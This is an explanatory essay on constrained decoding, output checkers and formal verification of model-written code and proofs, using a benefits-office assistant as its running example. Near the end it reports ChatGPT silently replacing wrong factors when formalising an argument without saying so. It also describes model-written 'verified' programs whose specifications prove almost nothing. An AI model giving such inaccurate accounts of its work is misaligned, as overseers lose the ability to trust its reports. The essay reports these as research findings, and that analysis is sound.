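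To reduce the number of outputs needed, Dang and colleagues also trained a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. The simpler model's chance of reaching a permitted output can be calculated exactly, and the software uses it as an estimate of h. In a test where a model had to call the right function with the right arguments, the estimate raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.5% with 16 outputs side by side. On SQL queries, it raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight outputs, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with only one. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without a mask, depending on the size of the simpler model. An operator might reasonably decide that a gain of two percentage points doesn't justify the extra time.

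Özgü and colleagues developed SHIM, a correction that takes less computation. They had a language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask and recorded which were valid. They then trained a small predictor to estimate h from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. A masking tool already tracks both states, so the predictor needs little extra computation. Training takes at most five minutes, but the developer must repeat it for every new grammar.

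SHIM was tested on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The distortion was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The table gives the averages. ASAp is an older method that uses each output it draws to learn which beginnings tend to fail.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
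| Ordinary mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, after 100 outputs | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

Logistic regression, the simpler of the two predictors, was even faster than the ordinary mask, probably because the model took fewer long detours. The evidence on SQL is thinner because Özgü and colleagues tried only four queries. The same predictor reduced the distortion on three of them and increased it on the fourth. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, compared with 3 to 4 seconds for SHIM.

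None of these corrections can let a forbidden output through, because they only reweight tokens that the mask already permits. Özgü and colleagues didn't test whether their corrected outputs were right more often, so the small gains Dang and colleagues found are the better guide to what an operator can expect.

### Type rules and checkers that reject valid code

A grammar can require a program to have matching brackets, but it usually can't check whether the program tries to multiply a name by a date. Many programming languages have type rules against such mistakes. When language models write code in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, about 94% of the compilation errors are type errors and 6% are syntax errors. Researchers have therefore built checkers that apply type rules during generation. For each candidate token, the checker tests whether the unfinished program could still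 be completed without breaking the rules. If it couldn't, the software tries another token.

Biagiola and colleagues tested the most advanced checker of this kind for TypeScript in June 2026, using six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short programming tasks. The models solved more tasks without the checker in nearly every setting, and in the few exceptions the difference was not significant. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5, the best model, solved 82.3% of one set of tasks without the checker and 72.3% with it. Running out of time or tokens can explain at most 3.5 points of that gap.

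The main cause was that the checker rejected valid programs. It didn't support imports, programmer-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the program. Biagiola and colleagues ran the checker on 4,231 programs that the smallest model had written without it and that compiled correctly. It rejected 982 of them (23%).

In one task, the model had to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. It began to call a function named "isPalindrome", which it would have defined a few lines later. The checker blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program followed every type rule but gave wrong answers. This is the Southgate problem again, except that the blocked continuation was valid. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it reached the limit.

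Developers can adapt the model to the checker. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models with a reward for programs that the checker accepts. Qwen-2.5 then solved 77.6% of the tasks with the checker, still fewer than the 82.0% it solved without the checker. After fine-tuning, the smallest model did about equally well with and without the checker, but mainly because its performance without the checker had fallen.

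The better remedy is a checker that accepts every valid output. To test this, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format whose whole syntax fits in a grammar. They then removed minor features from the grammar, none of which a file needs to express its content. The table gives the share of 100 tasks, each repeated ten times, in which the output exactly matched the reference file.

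| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | Comments forbidden | All optional spaces forbidden | Space before "=" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 31.3% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 40.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next (80B) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 15.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a lot and never hurt. It made no difference to the largest model, which hardly ever made syntax errors. But when the grammar forbade a single optional space, 97% of the largest model's attempts ran out of time or tokens. The space has no meaning in TOML, but the model had presumably seen it in most of the TOML files it was trained on.

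Even the complete grammar let some invalid files through. A TOML file may not define the same key twice, and the grammar can't track which keys have already appeared. Without a mask, 102 of Qwen-2.5's 1,000 files were invalid, 66 of them because of conflicting keys. With the complete grammar, 66 were still invalid. A program would have to check for such conflicts separately.

The benefits office can apply the same test to its own grammar before using it. The office would run the model without a mask on a few hundred real requests, have staff mark the acceptable outputs, and count how many of those the grammar rejects. If the model usually writes "10.00" and the grammar accepts only "10:00", the office can add "10.00" to the grammar and convert it to "10:00" afterwards.

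## What the restriction does to the quality of answers

A complete grammar blocks no valid output, but a model may still give worse answers when constrained by one. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that language models reason less accurately when they must answer in a fixed format such as JSON. Later researchers found similar losses but disagree about whether the mask causes them.

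Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking Before Constraining* that Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the 2024 experiments, solved 74.7% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote freely and a second model picked out the answer. It solved 48.9% when a mask kept its whole reply in JSON.

The 2024 experiments had flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found that some prompts for a task about people swapping dance partners told the model to choose one of four options but then listed seven. Some of the worked examples came from an unrelated task, such as "The Norwegian man was boring" with the answer "race". The software company dottxt, which sells constrained decoding, also objected that the comparison was unfair. But experiments with better prompts found losses too, so the flaws can't fully explain them.

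### Room to work

An output format can prevent a model from working through a problem before it answers. In an example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and may write only a single JSON field for the answer. It writes 27, the value of 2x − 1, which is only the first step of the solution. When it can write out its working first, it gives the right answer, 14.

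*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of restriction limits what any model of the usual design can compute. Such a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps per token. To do more, it has to write more tokens and read them back.

The proof describes the model as a circuit of threshold gates. Each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and the circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Earlier work had shown that a circuit of some constant depth C can reproduce the computation for one token. If the permitted set is finite, its longest output has a fixed number of tokens, N. Stacking N of these circuits gives a depth of N × C, which stays the same however long the request is. The problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates form the class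 TC⁰.

Some simple-sounding problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. A model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can't solve this for maps of every size unless TC⁰ equals NL, a class theorists widely believe is larger.

A grammar restores the lost power if it allows any amount of working before an answer from the permitted set. Banerjee and colleagues show that for any computer program that finishes in a reasonable time, some model can then carry out the program's steps in its working and end with the right permitted answer. The theorem doesn't show that a given trained model will do so. The limit on models that answer without working concerns requests of unlimited length, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail on a map of ten streets. The proof of that limit covers only finite sets of outputs, so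 it doesn't apply to a JSON form with a free-text field of any length, where the model can put its working.

The mask causes this limit only by leaving the model too few tokens. A classifier that picks one of the benefits office's 541 replies in a single step has the same limit, as does an unrestricted model that happens to reply with one word. The limit hardly matters when a claimant asks about opening hours, but it may matter when she asks for the first appointment after she gets back from a trip, at whichever office is open that afternoon.

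Banerjee and colleagues propose CRANE, a method that lets the model write freely until it produces the marker "<<". The software then applies the mask until the model produces ">>". They tested the method on school maths problems in which letters replace the numbers and the answer has to be a formula. The table gives the share of right answers for four of the nine models.

| Model | Mask throughout | Free working, no mask | CRANE |
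|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ (32B) | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The working takes time. The smallest model wrote 25 tokens on average with the mask throughout and 131 with CRANE.

In another test, models translated English statements into formal logic. Llama 3.1 8B did better with a mask throughout (39.4%) than with free working and no mask (32.0%), because without the mask the logic software could read only 57% of its translations. The grammar for this task also let the model put working in comments. CRANE again did best, with 46.3%.

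### The instruction and the mask

An operator who wants JSON usually both asks for it in the prompt and enforces it with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effects of the request and the mask separately. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. The models answered freely, or in JSON or one of three markup languages (XML, Markdown and LaTeX), with and without a mask. In the maths test, every format included a section for reasoning.

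For the six open-weight models, the format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format and no mask enforced it. On average, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss remained even with a fuller description of the format or examples of it.

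The format instruction probably makes answers worse by changing how much working the model writes. Of the formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the free answer to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the output the most.

Part of the loss in such experiments can come from the scoring. Lee and colleagues first used a program to compare the maths answers with the correct ones, but it often failed to recognise a right answer inside unfamiliar markup. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average loss in maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

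On the writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores by 5 to 16 points. The markup itself might have led the language model that judged the texts to score them lower, so the researchers removed it and had the model score the plain text. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the writing was worse.

Of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when asked for a format without a mask to enforce it than when they answered freely, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. With a JSON mask, the three newer models still did about as well or better. But with an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, so Lee and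 colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on JSON in a way that didn't carry over to other formats. An operator who wants an unusual format should therefore test the model with the mask on.

### Why two papers blame different causes

Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison and attribute the drop in scores to the mask. On 500 competition maths problems, asking for JSON lowered their models' scores by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. In a separate test, they counted an answer as right only if it was also in valid JSON. The table combines the two tests for four of the six models, which is a fair comparison only if both tests used much the same prompt.

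| Model | Free answer | JSON requested, any format accepted | JSON requested, only valid JSON accepted | JSON requested and enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Without a mask, the 7-billion-parameter model got 71.2% of the problems right, but only 40.4% both right and in valid JSON. It must often have written its solution in the usual way instead of the requested format. The mask therefore lowers the score by about 28 points if a person reads the answers, but raises it by 3 if the reader is a program that can read only JSON. Much of the loss that Reddy and colleagues attribute to the mask seems to come from using the format at all, and a model avoids that loss when it doesn't follow the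 format.

Maths in JSON also seems to be a hard case. Lee and colleagues found that the mask added about 4 points to the loss for that combination, instead of 1.6. JSON requires two backslashes wherever mathematical notation has one, so the mask may be blocking notation the model usually produces, much as the TOML grammar blocked a harmless space. Neither paper tested this.

### When a mask can only help

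*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares some authors with *Thinking Before Constraining*, argues that a well-designed mask doesn't lower accuracy. It proves this for the case where the prompt and working are fixed and the mask applies only to the final answer.

Suppose the right answer has T tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T. Without a mask, the probability of the right answer is the product of these numbers. Let Z₁ be the total probability of all the tokens that the mask allows at the first step, and so on for the other steps. The mask removes the other tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by Z, so the probability of the right answer becomes

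(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

If the right answer is in the allowed set, the mask can't make it less likely. At each step, the software divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. If an answer has two tokens and the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.5 at the first step and 0.8 at the second, the right answer becomes 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 times as likely. If the software always takes the most probable token, a model that would have written the right answer without a mask still writes it, because the mask never blocks any of its choices.

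The proof requires the right answer to be in the permitted set. When it isn't, its probability under the mask is zero.

This result is consistent with the distortion that masks cause, because the two involve different comparisons. In the Southgate example, the mask raises the probability of "Northern", the right office, from 9% to 14%, as the proof guarantees. But it raises the probability of "Southern" far more, which leaves "Northern" well below its fair share among the permitted answers.

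The comparison also depends on what counts as a right answer without the mask. Nguyen and colleagues accept only answers in exactly the format the prompt asks for. When Gemma 2 9B had to give both its working and its answer in JSON, it scored 0% on school maths problems without a mask and 86.7% with one. The 0% reflects formatting rather than maths ability, since only 0.2% of the replies without the mask were in the right format. Some models, for instance, put correct JSON inside the marks that set off code in a chat window. If the office's software can remove those marks, the reply is usable, and a mask that forbids them no longer meets the condition of the proof.

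### Ruling out wrong answers

A mask can enforce a format, rule out answers known to be invalid, or constrain the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish these three kinds of constraint and tested them on ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, using a separate, larger model to extract answers.

The largest gain came in a task where the model has to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B got 53.6% right when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. A mask that enforced the JSON format did not change the score. When the mask also required exactly four letters, the score rose by 17.4 points to 71.0%. In one case the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the four-letter requirement, it had to add a letter and wrote "oyaa".

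Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. In one case the model answered "h e n e", and the mask only removed the spaces, which a simple program could have done afterwards. Better models also have less to gain. Qwen3.5 27B went from 93.9% to 94.7% with the format enforced, and to 95.7% with the four-letter rule.

For the benefits office, the equivalent is a mask rebuilt from the appointments that are still free. The mask removes some wrong answers but doesn't identify which appointment the claimant wants.

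Constraining the reasoning had mixed effects. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had improved results in earlier research. On problems from a 2026 maths competition, Qwen3.5 27B's score rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, but Qwen3.5 4B's fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Designers rarely know in advance which line of reasoning will lead to the right answer, so they have little basis for enforcing one.

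### Reasoning first and formatting last

If a format interferes with reasoning, the obvious remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. In their earlier paper, Nguyen and colleagues let the model write freely until it produces the token that would normally end its reply. The software then starts the mask, and the model writes its final answer in JSON. In a two-pass alternative, one model answers freely and a second, often larger, model extracts the answer. The table compares both methods with a mask that applies from the start.

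| Task | Model | Mask throughout | Two passes | Free reasoning, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama 3 (8B) | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| School maths | Gemma 2 (9B) | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Last letters of names | Llama 3 (8B) | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Last letters of names | Gemma 2 (9B) | 39.0% | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Swapped partners | Llama 3 (8B) | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |
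| Swapped partners | Gemma 2 (9B) | 50.5% | 49.4% | 50.5% |

Starting the mask at the end of the reply adds only 5 to 20 tokens, but accuracy depends on which signal starts it. When an opening curly bracket could also start the mask, models sometimes wrote one in the middle of their working and had to answer before finishing. This lowered accuracy on school maths by more than 30%.

Lee and colleagues also tried two passes, in which the same model answers freely and then rewrites its answer in the required format. Compared with answering in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Using two passes roughly doubles the number of tokens.

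The study compared two passes with "thinking", a mode in which the model writes hidden notes before its visible answer. Thinking raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average and improved 43 combinations, but it made 11 worse. It didn't help with the writing tasks, where two passes recovered part of the lost quality. Two passes therefore look safer for an office that can't test every combination, while thinking looks better where tests show that it works.

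Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned decoding, another two-pass method, but one that keeps the guarantee. The model first writes a draft without restrictions, then writes the final output under a mask with the draft in its context. After reading a draft that ends with the right answer, the model gives the permitted tokens a much higher probability, so the mask removes less probability and distorts the choice less. Averaged over six models and four sets of problems, accuracy rose from 32.9% with an ordinary mask to 43.5%.

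Some of that gain comes from the extra tokens. When both methods used the same total number of tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% with a draft and 28.6% without one. It scored 35.0% when the draft could be as long as needed. The method adds little time when many requests run together. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, 500 problems took 1.78 minutes with a draft and 1.57 minutes without one.

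The second pass also introduces errors. In tests on four models, it turned between 16% and 27% of the right drafts into wrong final answers and corrected at most 3.3% of the wrong drafts. The 14-billion-parameter model got 76.0% of the maths problems right in its drafts but only 58.6% in its final outputs. The format required the model to restate all its steps as well as the answer. A form that asks only for an office, a date and a time requires less copying, so it should lose fewer right answers.

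### Smaller and older models

Small models gain the most from writing a draft first. On school maths, drafting raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The second pass can use a smaller model than the first. Reddy and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to write the drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce the final output, and the pair did better than a single 14-billion-parameter model under an ordinary mask.

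A model's training may matter more than its size. In the four-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues compared models that had to reason inside a JSON field with models that reasoned freely and used JSON only for the answer. A mask enforced the four-letter rule in both groups.

| Model | Working inside JSON | Working freely, answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 0.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 9.8% | 65.2% |
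| Llama 3 (8B) | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (2B) | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen3.5 2B is only slightly larger than Qwen3 1.7B and much smaller than Llama 3 8B, but it loses far less quality by working inside JSON. It is also the newest of the three, and developers have probably trained recent models on much more structured output. That would also explain why the newer commercial models lose so little. An office that runs a small model on its own computers should measure the loss for that model, since results for another model of the same size may not apply.

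### The wording of the schema

The model has to write the words in a schema, so the choice of words can affect accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A mask that allowed only the words "Positive" and "Negative" made almost no difference to accuracy. With the same prompt, they then used a mask that forbade those two words and allowed alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although the alternatives could express the same judgements. Qwen3.5 4B, for instance, fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.

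The benefits office might label its 60 approved answers with the codes its staff already use, such as "B17". A model is unlikely to associate that code with parking, so a label like "parking" is probably safer. The office's software can convert it to the code afterwards. The prompt should use the same labels as the schema.

A field for reasoning can act as an instruction to reason. Lee and colleagues found a few cases in which a format improved accuracy this way. When Olmo 3.1 32B answered logic puzzles without a required format, 16% of its replies were guesses without reasoning, and a format with a reasoning section prevented them. With one prompt, an XML reasoning section increased the length of Nemotron 3 Nano's typical answer from 160 tokens to more than 2,000. The reasoning field has to come before the answer field, because the model writes the fields in order and can't use reasoning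 it hasn't written yet.

Stricter types don't always help. Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field for school maths problems from any text to a whole number, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model fell to 63.0%, though the paper gives its earlier score as 73.2% in one place and 81.6% in another. Every answer in this test can be written as a whole number, so every right answer was still available. But a model that would otherwise have started with a currency sign or a word had to start differently. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't rule out such a loss, because the mask also applied to the working, and a change there can lead to a different answer.

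### What free reasoning does to the guarantee

When a model reasons freely and the mask applies only to its final answer, only that answer is guaranteed to be in the permitted set. The reasoning before it can contain anything, including false statements about benefits and, if the model has seen them, another claimant's details. The guarantee covers what the claimant receives only if the software removes the reasoning before sending the reply. A chat window that shows the model's text as it is generated would break the guarantee even if the mask worked correctly.

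If the office logs the working, staff and programs that search the log may also read it. If the system runs any command that appears in the model's text, a command in the working takes effect before the mask starts. The software should therefore act only on the final part and treat the rest as untrusted text.

The mask also has to start every time, but with CRANE, the model may never write the marker that starts it, or may run out of tokens first. For most of the models in the formula test, between 5% and 12% of the final formulas were still invalid. Starting the mask at the end of the reply is more reliable, because every reply has to end, and the software can limit the free text to leave enough tokens for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues report that all their outputs had a valid format with this method.

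In a two-pass system, the second pass determines whether the output is guaranteed to be in the set. A mask on that pass, as in draft-conditioned decoding, provides the guarantee whatever the draft contains. A second model that extracts the answer without a mask, as in the two-pass results for Llama 3 and Gemma 2, can write anything. Even with a mask, the second pass may copy the draft wrongly, so the office could have the assistant show the claimant the completed form and book the appointment only after she confirms it.

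## Checking finished outputs and actions before they take effect

A program can check a model's finished output before anyone reads it or any software acts on it. The model writes a draft without a mask, and the program releases it only if it passes the membership test. If the draft fails, the program asks for another. After a set number of failures, it sends a fallback that is itself in the permitted set, such as the benefits office's message that a person will reply. This loop can release only permitted outputs, whatever the model writes, but the office also pays for the rejected drafts.

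### Drafts and retries

Suppose the benefits assistant writes statements of recent payments, and a program checks each amount against the office's records and adds up the total. If each draft passes with probability p, independently of the others, the assistant needs 1/p drafts on average to get one that passes. The chance that T drafts in a row fail is (1 − p)ᵀ.

With p = 0.3 and no limit on drafts, the assistant writes an average of 3.3 drafts per request. With a limit of five, the average falls to 2.8, but all five drafts fail with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, so about one claimant in six gets the fallback. The office would have to allow 13 drafts to bring the share of fallbacks below 1%.

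These figures assume that every request is equally hard. If p is 0.55 for half of the requests and 0.05 for the other half, the average is still 0.3, but all five tries fail for 40% of requests instead of 17%. Retries don't help where p is zero. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), seven open-weight models wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, from plain descriptions of 11 problems. Within five tries, the best model produced an accepted program for six of the problems, while five of the models produced none.

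Retries also need some randomness, because a model that always takes the most probable token will write the same draft again. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that writes Dafny programs, normally runs the model at a temperature of zero and raises it to 0.3 when repairs stall. It allows five rounds, with up to 30 seconds for each check. Such systems usually show the model the checker's error messages so that it can repair the draft instead of starting again.

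If the check isn't sound, retrying after a failure lets more bad drafts through. Suppose 30% of drafts are good and pass, 2% are bad but pass anyway, and 68% fail. With one try, 2% of claimants receive a bad statement. With up to five tries, 5.3% do, because each retry is another chance for a bad draft to pass.

### When to check instead of masking

Some rules are easy to test on a finished output but hard to enforce token by token. If a payment statement gives the total at the top, a token mask would have to check at every later line whether the remaining amounts can still add up to it, while a check on the finished statement only has to add up the amounts. The TOML grammar that Biagiola and colleagues tested couldn't stop a file from defining the same key twice, but a program that reads the whole file can easily find the repetition.

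A check on finished outputs can also use existing software. For example, the ordinary TypeScript compiler accepts all the valid programs that the token-by-token checker in the same study rejected. Discarding failed drafts also avoids the distortion that masks cause, because the permitted outputs keep their original probabilities relative to each other.

Masking is better when the model rarely produces a permitted output without it. Qwen3-8B succeeded on the nested brackets about once in ten million attempts, so the loop would need about ten million drafts. Masking also lets the user watch the reply appear, whereas a finished text can't be shown until it has been checked. An office can use both, with a mask for the format and a check for the arithmetic. If the mask raises p, the chance that a draft passes, from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance that five drafts all fail drops from 17% to 0.03%.

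### Outputs that come with a proof

A program can't check some properties of an output by inspecting the output alone, but it may be able to check them if the model also supplies evidence. For example, a model can write code together with a proof that the code meets a written specification. The checker accepts the pair only if the proof is valid.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must be an axiom, an earlier theorem, or something that follows from previous steps by a fixed rule. A simple program can check any such proof one step at a time without understanding the argument. Finding the steps is much harder. If there are 10 plausible moves at each point and the proof takes 20 moves, there are 10²⁰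 possible sequences, and most of them don't reach a proof. No program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists.

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines in the proof language Lean.

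The largest example so far is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which is 17 million lines long, in November 2026. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One checking program accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes with 80.

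The permitted set in this case is every file that proves the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. This set is infinite, and until November nobody knew whether it had any members. A fixed list like the benefits office's could not have included the 17-million-line answer, because no one had thought of it. The membership test doesn't need a list, so it can accept an answer that goes far beyond what its designers know.

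OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any. A formal proof can't contain such an error, because the checker would reject the step where the sign changed.

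### How often models succeed

In the DafnyBench benchmark (2024), a model must restore the proof hints removed from 782 Dafny programs. The best model at the time succeeded on about 68% of them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes later tests in which the best single model reached about 89%. Writing the code as well as the proof was much harder. The Vericoding benchmark (2025) requires both, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) puts the success rate on its Lean problems at 27% when the benchmark came out.

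Those figures are now out of date. On Verina, a set of 189 textbook-style problems in Lean, the best early result that *AutoSpec* (2026) lists is 3.2%, for a single attempt. *P³* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was producing accepted code and proofs for 74.6% of Verina's problems, using a method that plans the program and its proof together. The same model and method succeeded on only 22.2% of tasks taken from real software libraries. In *AutoSpec*'s 159 tasks, the model is given the program and the specification and has to write only the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.0% of these tasks, with up to 100 turns for each.

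In October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reported proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of programming problems. The median proof took AI agents three minutes to write and cost about a dollar. The benchmark's designers had found that proofs were the main difficulty for the best models. The paper attributes the improvement to letting the agents work with Lean's feedback, in another example of the retry loop. However, the theorems they proved were restatements of those in the benchmark. The paper also leaves open how well the result carries over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

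For large programs, the share of specifications proved can be misleading. Easy specifications can inflate it, and a missing proof may mean that the code breaks the rule. An office that has proofs for 39 of its 40 rules can't assume that its software is 97.5% safe, since the remaining rule may be the most important. *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole software repositories, counts a task as solved only when the agent has proved every specification.

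### The specification gap

A proof shows that an output meets a written specification. If the specification leaves something out, the checker will accept an output that nobody wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets it, and the proof is valid, but its answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is wrong.

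They then examined what "verified" meant in an earlier system, which they rebuilt with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs on a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of those contained no statement about what the main program should return. The prompt had put the expected results into test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true while it checks the proof. Dafny had therefore proved only weaker properties, such as that the program would finish.

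Only 1.9% of the accepted outputs contained a required result that referred to a definition in the separate specification. This figure probably overstates the problem slightly, because it leaves out required results written directly into the program, which can be just as meaningful. But even if all of those were good, about 95% of the "verified" programs would still have had no meaningful required result.

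Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a link to the specification, but 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust programming problems. The specifications, which a model had also written, presumably did not exactly match the problems, though faulty tests or errors in the translation to Rust could also explain some of the failures.

One way to find a weak specification is to check whether it accepts wrong answers. VeriContest does this by turning the specification into a program and running it on outputs known to be incorrect. The benefits office could take 50 past claims, change each payment by a pound, and see whether its specification rejects all 50. An existing program can also serve as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses agents to find a faster version of a program and prove that it always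 gives the same results as the original. The agent may replace the whole algorithm, and nobody has to describe in logic what the program is for. However, if the office's old payment calculator applies a rule incorrectly, the new one will too.

Mathematicians face the same gap. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code didn't state the main theorem of the paper. For example, one manuscript claims to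 settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily have assumed that it did.

The amount people have to read varies widely. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes about two lines of Lean and uses definitions from Mathlib, a library that experts have vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers isolated this statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean, is much harder to vet because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of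 them not in Mathlib. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

The gap also affects text that accompanies a proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong argument for a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, OpenAI's paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem itself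 still holds.

Their objection matters most to people who want to learn from the written argument, but it also applies to the benefits assistant. If the assistant sends a claimant a verified calculation with a paragraph explaining it, the proof covers only the calculation. The paragraph can still give the wrong reason for the payment, and the claimant may base her appeal on that reason.

### Errors in the checker

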